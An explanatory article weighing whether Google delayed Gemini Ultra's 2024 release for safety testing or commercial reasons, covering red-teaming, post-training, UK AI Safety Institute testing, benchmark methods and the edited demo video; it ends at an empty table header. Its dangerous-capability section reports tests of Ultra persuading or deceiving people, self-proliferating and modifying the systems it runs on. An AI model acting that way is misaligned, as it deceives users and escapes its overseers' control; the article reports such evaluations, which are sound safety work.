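# Google's delayed release of Gemini Ultra for safety testing, 2023–2024

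## What Google announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024

Gemini Ultra was a large language model, a program that answers questions and carries out written tasks by repeatedly predicting the next word. Google announced it on 6 December 2023 as the largest of three models in a new family, Gemini. The company released the two smaller models, Pro and Nano, within days, but held Ultra back, saying that its safety checks and training were unfinished. On 8 February 2024, 64 days after the announcement, Google released Ultra through a paid chatbot. Google may have paused to make sure that a powerful system was fit for release, or it may have announced the model early, under pressure from a rival, and then needed two months to finish it. Which explanation fits better depends largely on what exactly Google said it would do and who could use the model at each date.

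### Google before Gemini

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed. It showed LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the public. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that their system had similar abilities but might spread false information, and that the company had decided to wait.

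On 6 February 2023, less than two years after holding back an earlier chatbot over its risks, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Microsoft was due to show a search engine that used OpenAI's technology the next day. Viewers noticed that Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in the launch demonstration. Google's shares fell eight per cent, and employees on an internal forum called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". Pichai asked 80,000 staff to spend two to four hours testing the chatbot. Some employees raised safety and ethical objections and urged the leadership not to launch it. According to press reports, executives overruled a negative risk assessment from Google's AI ethics team. Bard opened on 21 March 2023 to a waiting list in the US and the UK, with a notice that it might display "inaccurate or offensive information".

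Pichai presented Gemini on 10 May 2023, at Google's annual developer conference, and said it was still early in development. Google had just merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind, which was responsible for building Gemini. Several companies had access to an early version by September, according to press reports.

### The announcement of 6 December

Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented the three models together in *Introducing Gemini* (2023). Nano, which is small enough to run on a phone, went into Google's Pixel 8 Pro, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. Google began using a fine-tuned version of Pro in Bard the same day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Users in the UK and the European Economic Area had to wait; Google said it was still working with regulators there.

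Outside developers got Pro a week later, on 13 December, through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Google offered the API through AI Studio, a free web tool for building prototypes, and Vertex AI, its platform for cloud customers. Google said only that Ultra, which had the best test scores in the announcement, would be released "early next year".

Google said that before making Ultra "broadly available", it was finishing "extensive trust and safety checks", which included red-teaming by outside groups, and "further refining" the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the meantime, Google promised to let selected customers, developers, partners, and safety and responsibility experts experiment with the model. It described their feedback as part of the same process.

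Some reports attributed the delay only to safety testing. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, for instance, said Google needed to complete trust and safety testing but didn't mention the further training. A week after the announcement, Google's *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* promised Ultra "after further fine-tuning, safety testing" and a round of feedback, now listing fine-tuning first. On 13 December, Gokturk (2023), in *Gemini, Google's most capable model, is now available on Vertex AI*, described early access to Ultra as still to come, while SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same day that a select number of Vertex AI users already had the model.

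### Red-teaming and post-training

Red-teaming a chatbot means acting as a hostile user and trying to make it produce what its rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. Outsiders are useful for this because a developer's own staff tend to test for failures they have already thought of.

The further training that Google described is part of a stage called post-training. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text and, in Gemini's case, images, audio and video. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it a usable one. In fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and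 developers then adjust the main model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

*Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's technical report, describes how Google developed the model. The team scored answers for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, and combined the three scores in a weighted sum. It also had to balance examples where the model should refuse against examples where it should help. To address harmful text, the team listed about 20 kinds of harm, assembled prompts likely to elicit them, and compared the model's responses side by side. It made new training examples wherever it found a weakness, and ran its evaluations again after each round of fixes.

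Post-training can change a model a good deal. Human fact-checkers found errors in 7.9% of answers from a version of Pro without training aimed at factual accuracy, and in 3.4% of answers from the final version. On questions that had no answer, the version without this training never acknowledged the problem, while the final version did so about 69% of the time. The Gemini Team used an instruction-tuned version of Ultra for a coding test, so Ultra had also been through some post-training by December. This fits Google's phrase "further refining".

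The phrase is also hard to classify because the same training makes a chatbot both safer and a better product, and a red team's findings can become training material for the next round. The announcement's wording is compatible with a company doing only safety work in December 2023 and with one under commercial pressure to finish its assistant, since both would have been running RLHF.

### What Google had promised governments

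In 2023, governments asked AI companies to test their models before releasing them. In July, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external security testing before release. The Gemini Team cites those commitments as one source of the topics its outside testers covered. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, companies agreed to work with governments on testing advanced models before and after release. The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (2024) at the summit for this purpose. The institute describes itself as the world's first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety.

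Gemini was the first big model announced after the Bletchley summit. Hassabis told reporters that Ultra would go through external red-teaming and that Google would share the results with the US government, in line with the executive order. He said the company was still discussing with the UK government how its AI Safety Institute would test the model. Those talks concerned only Ultra, because Pro and Nano did not count as frontier models.

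By early February the British institute had gained access to unreleased models including Ultra, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short item on a Financial Times report. The item also notes that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the institute found risky. Access does not show that the institute completed an evaluation. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*, asked Google about this a week after Ultra went on sale. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, said that the company was keeping its promises to governments, but did not specify whether the institute had evaluated any Gemini model. Kahn wrote that Google was sharing safety information voluntarily and was not waiting for approval.

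### The launch of 8 February

Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Bard, announced the release and a new name for the chatbot in *Bard becomes Gemini* (2024). Bard became Gemini, and its free version continued to run on Pro, in more than 40 languages. The version with Ultra, which Google had called Bard Advanced in December, became Gemini Advanced. It worked in English in more than 150 countries and territories, and cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial, as part of a subscription that included two terabytes of storage. In December, Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) had reported in *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public* that the advanced chatbot would go to a test audience first. In February, Google opened it to paying subscribers generally.

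Hsiao's post matches the December sentence almost clause by clause. Hsiao wrote that Google had "conducted extensive trust and safety checks, including external red-teaming", and had "further refined the underlying model" with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning based on human feedback. Hsiao referred readers to an updated technical report for details, which the Gemini Team had promised in December to publish before Ultra became generally available. A week later, Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that the refinement since December had made Ultra "safer for a wider release". Google gave assurances in both posts that it had done the work, but in neither did it name a problem the checks found or a result that would have made it wait longer.

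### Who could build with Ultra

TechTarget's *Google turns Bard AI into Gemini, launches Gemini Advanced* accurately described the Gemini Advanced chatbot as "generally available", but a chatbot subscription gives narrower access than general availability of a model. Subscribers type questions into Google's own product, while developers with API access can build the model into other software and send it thousands of requests. Outside researchers also usually use API access to test a model systematically.

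On launch day, Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our Gemini era* that Google would share details for developers and cloud customers the following week. Google then published two conflicting accounts on 15 February. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that developers and cloud customers could begin building with Ultra that day in both AI Studio and Vertex AI, but Google (2024) wrote on its developer blog that Ultra "continues to roll out to select developers and partners" in AI Studio.

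The more restrictive version is better supported. OODA Loop's *Google Makes More Gemini Models Available to Developers* (2024) reports that Google called Ultra generally available on Vertex AI "via allowlist", meaning to customers on an approved list, and comments that this "isn't exactly how general availability generally works". Techzine's *Google offers more developers access to Gemini models* also reports that Pro was available to all Vertex AI customers and Ultra only to those on the list. Google Cloud's release notes for Vertex AI record a public preview of Pro on 13 December and its general availability on 15 February. They have no entry for Ultra up to 29 March 2024, where that run of notes ends.

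Google had said in December that it would roll Ultra out to developers and enterprise customers early in the new year, but it did so only for those it selected. The 64-day figure therefore measures the wait for a paid chatbot. As far as these notes show, developers without an invitation were still waiting at the end of March. Google's posts do not explain the restriction. Limiting access to approved customers lets a company watch how a risky model behaves in other people's software, and it is also a simple way to ration a model that is expensive to run.

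On 15 February, seven days after Ultra went on sale, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model. Its "mixture of experts" design reduced the computing power it needed by passing each request through only some parts of the network. It could take in up to a million tokens, roughly 700,000 words, compared with 32,000 tokens for the Gemini 1.0 models. Pichai and Hassabis said its quality was comparable to Ultra's. Google first offered it to a limited group of developers and business customers.

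## The case that the delay was caution

On this reading, Google held Ultra back because it was more capable than anything the public could already use. In the December version of *Gemini*, the Gemini Team rated Pro as comparable with several leading models of the time and Ultra as better than all of them. Pro would have given a hostile user little that other chatbots did not already offer. Nobody yet knew what Ultra might help that user do, so it made sense to release Pro at once and test Ultra before releasing it.

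Hassabis had committed Google DeepMind to this kind of testing well before Google announced Ultra. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met him and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024), quotes Hassabis calling for a collective effort on "robust safety tests and evaluations".

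In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), an annual account of how it applies its ethical rules, Google repeated its plan for early access to Ultra and wrote that its process could mean "a cautious and gradual go-to-market approach involving rigorous testing". Google was also researching the security risks of its largest Gemini model and planning new ways to evaluate them.

A company can make such statements whatever its motives, so the case that the delay was caution depends on what Google tested and whether a bad result could have kept Ultra off the market.

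### Two versions of the technical report

The December version of *Gemini* has about four pages on safety. The Gemini Team explained that developers ran some evaluations during training to improve the model. A separate group ran "assurance" evaluations at milestones, using test questions kept out of training so that the model could not learn the answers. Groups outside Google ran further tests. The team gave only a few results, all for Pro. It reported that safety training had dealt with most of the harmful text found in Pro's answers without making them noticeably less helpful. It left Ultra's results to a promised update.

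The later version of *Gemini* reports tests on Ultra itself. It gives the number of testers, lists areas where the model still did badly, and adds a model card, which summarises a model's abilities and limits. It uses the chatbot's new name, Gemini Advanced, so it must have been published when Ultra went on sale or afterwards, too late for outsiders to use the results to argue for a longer wait.

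The team dated only two sets of tests, and both dates support Google's account. Its red team attacked a December 2023 checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and outside groups had access to a December checkpoint for "a number of weeks". That checkpoint was saved no earlier than 1 December, and Google announced Ultra on 6 December, so most of the outside testing must have come after the announcement. The team had begun working with these outside groups in 2023, so the groups were very likely testing Ultra during the delay, as Google had said they would.

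### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The Gemini Team also tested whether Ultra could help cause large-scale harm, and described these dangerous-capability evaluations as an early warning system. It ran them on checkpoints with greater or new abilities, and ran content-safety tests on every version that went into a Google product. The later version of *Gemini* covers dangerous-capability evaluations in five areas.

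| Risk | What Google did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gave Pro, Ultra and Gemini Advanced a command line and set them capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises on deliberately weak systems. Also asked Gemini models to spot security flaws and fixes in source code. | Ultra and Gemini Advanced could solve various entry-level challenges. All the models struggled when a challenge needed longer exploration and planning. Accuracy on source code was "notably low". |
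| Persuasion and deception | Had Pro and Ultra try to persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversations. | The models sometimes succeeded, but the overall results were mixed. |
| Self-proliferation | Gave autonomous agents that ran on Pro and Ultra difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. | The agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. |
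| Situational awareness | Gave Pro and Ultra an incentive to work out what systems they were running on and change them. | Without hints, the models generally failed to notice the opportunity. |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Had experts judge answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including how useful the answers would be to a non-expert. Also asked Ultra and Gemini Advanced more than 360 closed questions on chemical hazards. | The models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm. |

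These findings were mostly reassuring, and none of them is a reason why Ultra should have waited. They don't count against the view that the delay was caution, because Google had to run the tests to get them. A company that tests a model before release will often learn that it could safely have released it sooner.

A more serious problem is that the team did not publish how many hacking challenges Ultra solved, how many people it deceived or how many of the chemical questions it answered correctly. It promised more detail in a separate paper. From the summary alone, a reader could not tell whether Ultra was far below a worrying level or just under it.

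Google had not published what test results it would consider worrying. The December version of *Gemini* says that the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group, had set "specific evaluation targets" in areas such as child safety, but Google did not publish the targets or say whether Ultra met them. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result would have stopped the launch or only added to a list of things to fix. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was comparing its results with Critical Capability Levels, thresholds that it had defined in its Frontier Safety Framework.

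There is some evidence that Google's reviewers could impose conditions on releases. Google wrote that it released generative AI products to the public only after adding the safeguards its reviewers recommended or required. It carried out more than 500 ethics reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. But reviewers who can require safeguards cannot necessarily stop a flagship product, and Google gave no example of a review that had delayed Ultra.

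### Harmful answers and red-teaming

Google also tested for more ordinary harms, such as hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice. In the text tests described in *Gemini*, a language model wrote hostile prompts in 12 languages, starting from examples that human testers had collected and checked. Automatic classifiers and human raters then judged the answers. The team tested the model without the safety filters that protect ordinary users, so the results showed how the model itself behaved. *Gemini* reports that violations fell over time but gives no rate. It lists medical advice and harassment as areas with particular room for improvement.

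Ultra and Pro had "similar safety profiles" on the text tests and similar results on video. This weakens the case that the delay was caution, because Google put Pro into Bard on the day it announced Ultra. If the two models were about equally likely to give abusive answers or bad medical advice, those harms do not explain why Google released only one of them.

Google could reply that it learned this only by testing Ultra. It could also point to dangerous capabilities, which might make a stronger model riskier even if it were just as polite. The cybersecurity results partly support this, since the team credited only Ultra and Gemini Advanced with solving entry-level challenges. But the team gave no separate scores for Pro, so the size of the gap is unknown.

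The image tests exposed a weakness that Google then reduced. Experienced content moderators found provocative images and wrote questions about them, and the models' answers sometimes broke the rules. Safety training on text had not carried over to prompts that combined text and images, so the team made new training examples for such prompts. It reported "notable improvements" in the latest versions of Pro and Ultra. This is how testing before release should work, although the team did not say whether it found and fixed the problem during the 64 days.

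The models still made unfounded guesses about people in pictures and videos when asked to, and some of the guesses about videos reinforced stereotypes. They also worked less well on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. On one standard test of bias in text, their average score was close to zero, meaning that they neither favoured stereotypes nor went against them. But the team warned that models now scored close to 99% accuracy on most such tests, which left little room to detect remaining bias.

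Google's red team attacked Ultra in two ways. In the first, testers played the part of a particular attacker, from a determined amateur with a few hours to an expert who could retrain the model. They tried to achieve that attacker's goals, such as extracting private data or disrupting the service. They found that simple tricks could make early versions of the model break their safety rules, and the team used this to strengthen later versions.

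In the second, testers drew on medical expertise, fact-checking and their own experience of discrimination, and compared mild attacks with determined ones. Even mild attacks exposed weaknesses in several areas of Google's content policy, and determined attacks succeeded more often. The team said it was still working on these weaknesses.

Google did not wait until Ultra could resist attack. Its competitors did not meet that standard either. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests of publicly available models in April 2024, which found that even basic attacks could defeat the models' safeguards. If Google had required Ultra to resist such attacks before release, it would probably have had to wait much longer than two months.

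The team tested the chatbot separately, with its filters and other protections in place. According to *Gemini*, 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. The team also collected more than 100,000 safety ratings. A wider staff trial attracted tens of thousands of employees in its first 14 hours, and they submitted about 100,000 queries or conversations.

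These figures show that Google put real effort into testing, but they give little evidence of how safe the chatbot was, because the team did not publish what share of the ratings recorded a violation. Some of the work was ordinary product development. For example, testers checked the chatbot's tone, and researchers interviewed staff about using it. The team used the results to improve the model's performance as well as its safety.

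### Testers from outside Google

Google collected outside feedback on Gemini Advanced from 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders" and from another 50 power users recruited by a contractor. The first group commented on coding and general usefulness as well as safety, so they were closer to early customers than to independent safety examiners. A partner agency also supplied security specialists, who tried to get past the chatbot's safeguards.

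*Gemini* explains that Google post-trained its models in two ways, one for its own chatbot and one for developers who use the API. The domain experts, a small set of independent groups, tested the developer version of Ultra for cyberattacks, weapons risks, social harms and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The public, however, first got Ultra through the chatbot. Both versions shared the same underlying model, so the experts' findings about its knowledge and abilities probably applied to both, but their findings about when it refused a request may not have carried over as well.

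Google called the version that it gave these groups "production-ready". This supports the view that the delay was caution, since it suggests that Google already had a working model in December. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot, which had its own post-training.

The groups had a good deal of freedom. Google chose them and advised them on what to cover, but they designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently. Some sent the model large batches of questions through the API, while others used a chat window. They could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or test the model as it was before post-training. Google did not name the groups or publish their findings. (By the time of Gemini 3, Google DeepMind (2025) was naming some of its outside testers, including Apollo Research.)

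With access to the weights, testers could have examined the model more deeply by retraining it to stop refusing requests and then seeing what it could do. Google's customers could not retrain it this way either, so testing without the weights was a fair check of what a customer might manage. It was a poorer guide to what would happen if someone stole the model.

The same trade-off applies to safety filters. Groups that used the API could turn some filters down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with them on, to resemble normal use. A filter can hide a dangerous ability that a user might later find a way to reach. Google partly made up for this by running its own content tests without the filters, but outsiders have only Google's summary of those results.

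### Testing by the British government

The strongest outside evidence comes from the AI Safety Institute, because Google did not run or fund it. On 5 February 2024, three days before Ultra went on sale, Hogarth announced that the institute had begun testing models from leading companies before release. The tests covered chemical, biological and cyber risks, effects on society, models' ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. Hogarth did not name a model, but Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, another summary of that month's Financial Times report, gives Ultra as an example.

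Nearly a year later, three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the institute had tested Ultra before its public launch. Two of them said the test found no significant, previously unknown risks.

The AI Safety Institute's own statements fit this account. In May 2024 it wrote that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", and that the Chancellor had announced this in the spring Budget. It did not say which model. According to press reports that spring, OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute early access to their next models, and Anthropic had not yet allowed it to test a model before release. Ultra is therefore the most likely candidate. This also suggests that Google was ahead of its main competitors in keeping the promise companies had made at Bletchley. The institute later listed OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google DeepMind as companies that had worked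 with it to test their most advanced models.

The institute had limited access to the models. According to TIME, the government first asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request once they saw they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, so that they could not watch the institute's work and adjust their models to pass. The institute agreed not to type classified information into the models, so its testers asked about harmless substitutes. For example, a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could probably do the same for a dangerous one.

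Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such tests could find dangers but not rule them out. "The science of evaluations is not strong enough," he said. The institute often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The public therefore cannot check the reassuring result for Ultra.

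The institute could not have stopped the launch, because companies had no legal duty to act on its findings. China Daily, summarising the Financial Times, reported that companies were pressing the institute to work faster and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. Google let the government examine Ultra when it could have refused, which is evidence of caution, but Google still decided when to release the model.

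## The case that competition and an unfinished model set the timing

People who doubt that caution explains the delay usually claim that Ultra was unfinished in December 2023, so Google had nothing to release, and that Google announced it anyway because it needed an answer to OpenAI. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company can fall behind schedule without a rival, or announce a finished model early to upstage one. Most of the detail about the state of the model comes from unnamed people, while much of the evidence about the announcement is in Google's own publications.

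### Reports that Ultra was not ready

In September 2023 The Information, a technology news site, cited three unnamed people who said some companies had early access to Gemini, and took this as a sign that Google was close to a release. By 16 November the schedule had slipped, according to its article *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*. Two unnamed people with direct knowledge said Google had told some cloud customers and partners that they would get Gemini by November, but was now telling them not to expect it before the first quarter of 2024.

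The details about the model came from one person who had worked on it. This person said outside developers had already tested smaller versions, but Google was still finalising the largest. It was unclear whether that model was as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. A Google spokesperson declined to comment on "rumors or speculation".

In early December The Information reported that Google had postponed Gemini's public debut until January, again citing two unnamed people. One of them said that Pichai had cancelled launch events in California, New York and Washington because the model did not reliably handle some questions in languages other than English. 9to5Google's *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January*, which summarises the same report, says the Washington event was for politicians and policymakers. It also quotes The Information's sources as saying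 that Google had matched GPT-4 "in some respects". On 4 December The Information reported, citing one person, that Google now planned an online preview that week.

*The end-of-year AI rush* (Heath, 2023), a newsletter from The Verge, gave a similar account two days after the announcement. Heath had heard that Google shelved several in-person events over concerns about the model's performance. The newsletter did not identify a source, so this may be independent confirmation or the same people talking to another reporter.

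The Information published its reports before Google publicly explained the delay, and its sources described problems with quality, not safety. The sources were also right about things outsiders could soon check. Google did hold a preview that week and promise Ultra for early 2024. Their accuracy on these points is some reason to believe them about the state of the model.

If Google was telling customers by mid-November to wait until the first quarter, the checks it announced on 6 December did not push the release back, because Ultra went on sale within that quarter. Google may, however, have allowed time for safety testing when it set that schedule.

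The language problem is a good reason to cancel a grand launch for a supposedly global product, but it does little to explain why Google waited two more months and then, in February, sold Gemini Advanced only in English. If poor answers in other languages had been the only obstacle, Google could have released Ultra in English in December, as it did with Pro in Bard.

Ultra could also work in languages other than English. On school mathematics problems translated into 11 languages, it scored 79.0% against GPT-4's 74.5%, according to the December version of *Gemini*. The weakness may have been in post-training. In the later version, the Gemini Team wrote that extending the chatbot from English to more than 40 languages had raised "research challenges in data quality". The team partly solved them by adapting English examples to local cultures, for instance by replacing the US president with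 the Japanese prime minister.

### What Google's leaders said on the record

Some of the evidence that Ultra was unfinished comes from Pichai's on-the-record remarks. On Google's October earnings call, he said the company was still "working through getting the model ready", as quoted in UC Today's *Google Delays Launch of GPT-4 Rival Gemini* (2023). At a public event on 16 November, The Information reported, he said Google wanted to release Gemini 1.0 as soon as possible and to make sure it was "competitive, state of the art". Pichai had therefore publicly made competitiveness a goal for the release three weeks before Google attributed the wait to safety checks and further training.

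The day before the announcement, Platformer asked Hassabis whether Gemini would have abilities that earlier models lacked. He expected some new ones and said that finding them was partly why Google was testing Ultra. "We're kind of in beta," he said, explaining that Google wanted to check the model for safety and responsibility and to see how else it could be fine-tuned. Beta software works well enough to try out but is not ready for general sale. Hassabis led the laboratory that built the model, so his description is the clearest evidence that Ultra was unfinished. It shows just as clearly that safety checks were part of the remaining work.

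Google's published results fit the remark. The December version of *Gemini* gives exam scores for Ultra, but it has human judges' comparisons of answers only for Pro. The later version adds human evaluations of the finished chatbot, Gemini Advanced. When prompts contained several instructions, Gemini Advanced followed 87.4% of them, against 77.8% for the free chatbot with Pro. Google may not have had an Ultra assistant good enough to show judges in December.

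However, the team published no comparison of Ultra before and after the delay. Ultra's scores on the main text tests are identical in both versions of the paper, even on a coding test that used a post-trained model. Either the team did not repeat the tests, or the extra training did not change those abilities. The public therefore cannot tell how much Ultra improved during the delay, or in what ways.

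In *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, Albergotti (2025) asked Hassabis whether building a model that handled images and video as well as text had slowed Gemini's release. Hassabis replied that this made it "harder to get it to work", because developers have to add the new kinds of data without making the model worse at language. That helps to explain why Google took most of 2023 to build Gemini, but it explains little about the 64 days, when the basic model already existed.

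### Why announce in December

The Information suggested that Google had a reason to announce Ultra even if it was not ready, because a preview could relieve some of the pressure from investors, who wanted proof that Google could catch up with OpenAI. Google's cloud sales growth had slowed while Microsoft's had accelerated, partly because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT also had millions of users whose conversations helped OpenAI improve its models, and Bard had not attracted a comparable following.

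Several commentators read the announcement this way. Martin Peers wrote in The Information that day that Google had answered ChatGPT with Pro, a product comparable to what OpenAI had released a year earlier, and that much of the coverage missed this because the more competitive model was not out. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, noted that late November to Christmas is normally a quiet period for launches, and that Google had announced Gemini suddenly after reports of a delay. Both writers inferred Google's motive from the timing, and neither cited anyone at Google who said the company had announced early to impress investors.

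Commercial priorities may also explain who got Ultra first. In November, one of The Information's unnamed sources thought Google was delaying Ultra for cloud customers so that it could strengthen its own consumer products before giving outside developers the model. Google followed that order in February, selling Ultra through its own chatbot while limiting developers' access. But outside testers had received a version for developers that Google called "production-ready" in December. If that description was accurate, an unfinished model does not explain why developers waited longest.

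### The comparison with GPT-4

Google's main evidence that it had caught up was Ultra's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The December version of *Gemini* reported a score of 90.04%, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators had estimated for human experts and well above the previous best result, GPT-4's 86.4%. But the two models had answered the questions under different conditions.

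GPT-4's score came from "five-shot" prompting, in which the tester shows the model five example questions with their answers and then asks the real one. Ultra's came from a method that the Gemini Team had devised, which builds on chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method works as follows:

1. The model reasons through the same question 32 times and gives 32 answers.
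2. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts.
3. If too few agree, the tester discards all 32 and uses the answer that the model gives directly, without written reasoning.

The team chose the required level of agreement for each model individually, using a separate set of questions. The idea is that written reasoning can do more harm than good when a model keeps reaching different conclusions. The team also ran GPT-4 with this method through OpenAI's API and published results for simpler methods.

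| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five example questions | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer, without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned answers, without the fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback to a direct answer | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the method that Google had designed. The fallback raised Ultra's score by about five points and barely changed GPT-4's. Google disclosed the scores from the other methods, putting the five-shot scores in the main results table and the rest in an appendix. The comparison in the last row is fair in that both models used the same method. But chatbot users normally get one answer to a question, not the consensus of 32, and GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the simpler methods.

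The main result for images has a similar problem. On college-level questions about pictures, the team reported 62.4% for Ultra and 56.8% for GPT-4, but Ultra had 32 attempts at each question and GPT-4 had one. With one attempt each, Ultra scored 59.4%, which cuts its lead from 5.6 points to 2.6.

Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on most of the other text tests was small. It scored 53.2% against 52.9% on competition mathematics, and 83.6% against 83.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. It led more clearly on one coding test, 74.4% to 67.0%, but was well behind on a test of common sense, 87.8% to 95.3%. The team reasonably objected that a high score on the common-sense test could reflect what a model had read more than how well it reasoned, since a little extra training on certain web pages raised Ultra's score to 96.0%.

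From these numbers, Ultra appears to have been about as good as GPT-4. That was a real achievement for a company that had been behind all year, and it fits the anonymous claim that Google had matched GPT-4 "in some respects". But the announcement implied a stronger model. Hardly anyone outside Google could yet test Ultra to check the results, although anyone could pay to test GPT-4, as Google itself did in November.

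### The demonstration video

Google also published a video, "Hands-on with Gemini", in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands and comment on what it saw, such as a duck as the person drew it. The video had a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch, which called the demonstration "pretty much faked".

The conversation had not happened as shown, and Olson called the video "a feat in spin". A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg Opinion that the company had prompted the model with still images from the footage and typed text. Google's description of the video on YouTube disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the model's answers, but Gizmodo (2023) pointed out that the description did not cover all the editing. A post on Google's developer blog showed that the real prompts differed from those in the video.

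Google defended the video. Vinyals said that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023) reported that Hsiao told a conference the video was "completely real", although Google had shortened parts. These replies address the charge that Google invented the model's answers, but not the complaint that viewers saw a fluent spoken conversation when the model had received photographs and text.

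The video shows that Google was willing to make Gemini look more finished than it was. This supports the view that the announcement was partly marketing, but it is not evidence about why Google held Ultra back.

### An unreleased model against one on sale

Critics objected most to the choice of models. Google compared Ultra, which the public could not use, with GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. The model available in Bard was Pro. The Tom's Guide article *Google called out for making Gemini Ultra AI seem more impressive* judged Bard with Pro roughly equal to the free version of ChatGPT, and predicted that Ultra would only match the paid version. Platformer also saw Pro as Google's answer to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, but stressed that it was hard to compare models its staff had not yet used.

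Publishing results before a product goes on sale isn't unusual, and Google said plainly that Ultra would come later. But for two months Google could advertise a lead over GPT-4 that customers couldn't test for themselves. OpenAI could also improve its own model in that time, so a narrow lead in December might be worth little by February.

Some reactions were warmer once Ultra was on sale. On launch day Fortune (2024) quoted an analyst, Dekate, who thought Google had "leapfrogged the competition" with Gemini's ability to handle several kinds of data. Dekate also pointed to YouTube's archive as training material that rivals could not match, and to the merged laboratory's ability to produce new models quickly. Fortune concluded that Google was not relying on performance alone to win customers. Gemini 1.5 Pro arrived a week later, which fits Dekate's point about speed but left Ultra little time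 as Google's newest model.

### Whether an unfinished model is an unsafe one

Google's defenders can accept that Ultra was unfinished and still argue that Google delayed it for safety. According to the later version of *Gemini*, the team reduced safety risks in Ultra "mostly through post-training", the stage that Google said in December was incomplete.

The reported language problem could have been partly a safety problem. The team used local experts to choose topics for safety training, because the groups most likely to face hate speech differ between, for example, Japan and the United States. A model that handled other languages unreliably might also have failed to recognise abuse in them. The Information's source did not say what kind of questions the model handled badly, so this is only a possibility.

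However, the team distinguished between general training, which covers every kind of request, and safety training, which concentrates on the small share of requests likely to produce harmful answers. Google did not say how much of the remaining work was of each kind, so the fact that the assistant was unfinished supports the commercial explanation and the cautious one about equally.

A purely commercial company may also delay a model if it expects a bad launch to do more damage than a late one. Google had learned this from Bard, whose mistake in its first demonstration still troubled some of the staff involved, an unnamed employee told The Information. This weakens the defenders' argument that a company that cared only about the race would have released Ultra at once, though the argument has some merit because Google accepted two months of criticism for advertising a model that nobody could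 buy.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, made the same connection before the announcement, in SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly postpones launch of next-gen chatbot Gemini until early next year* (2023). Mueller thought Google had probably learned from rushing Bard out while it was unreliable. He added that the recent turmoil on OpenAI's board had reduced the pressure on Google to hurry. Google announced Gemini three days later, so any relief from that pressure was not enough for it to delay the announcement until Ultra was ready.

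## How Google has released its models since

After Gemini Ultra, Google released some of its leading models on the day it announced them and made users wait for others. The length of the wait is a poor measure of how much safety testing Google did, because a company can finish its tests before it announces a model.

| Model | Announced | Open to subscribers or the public | Wait | Testing that Google described | Published results |
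|---|---|---|---|---|---|
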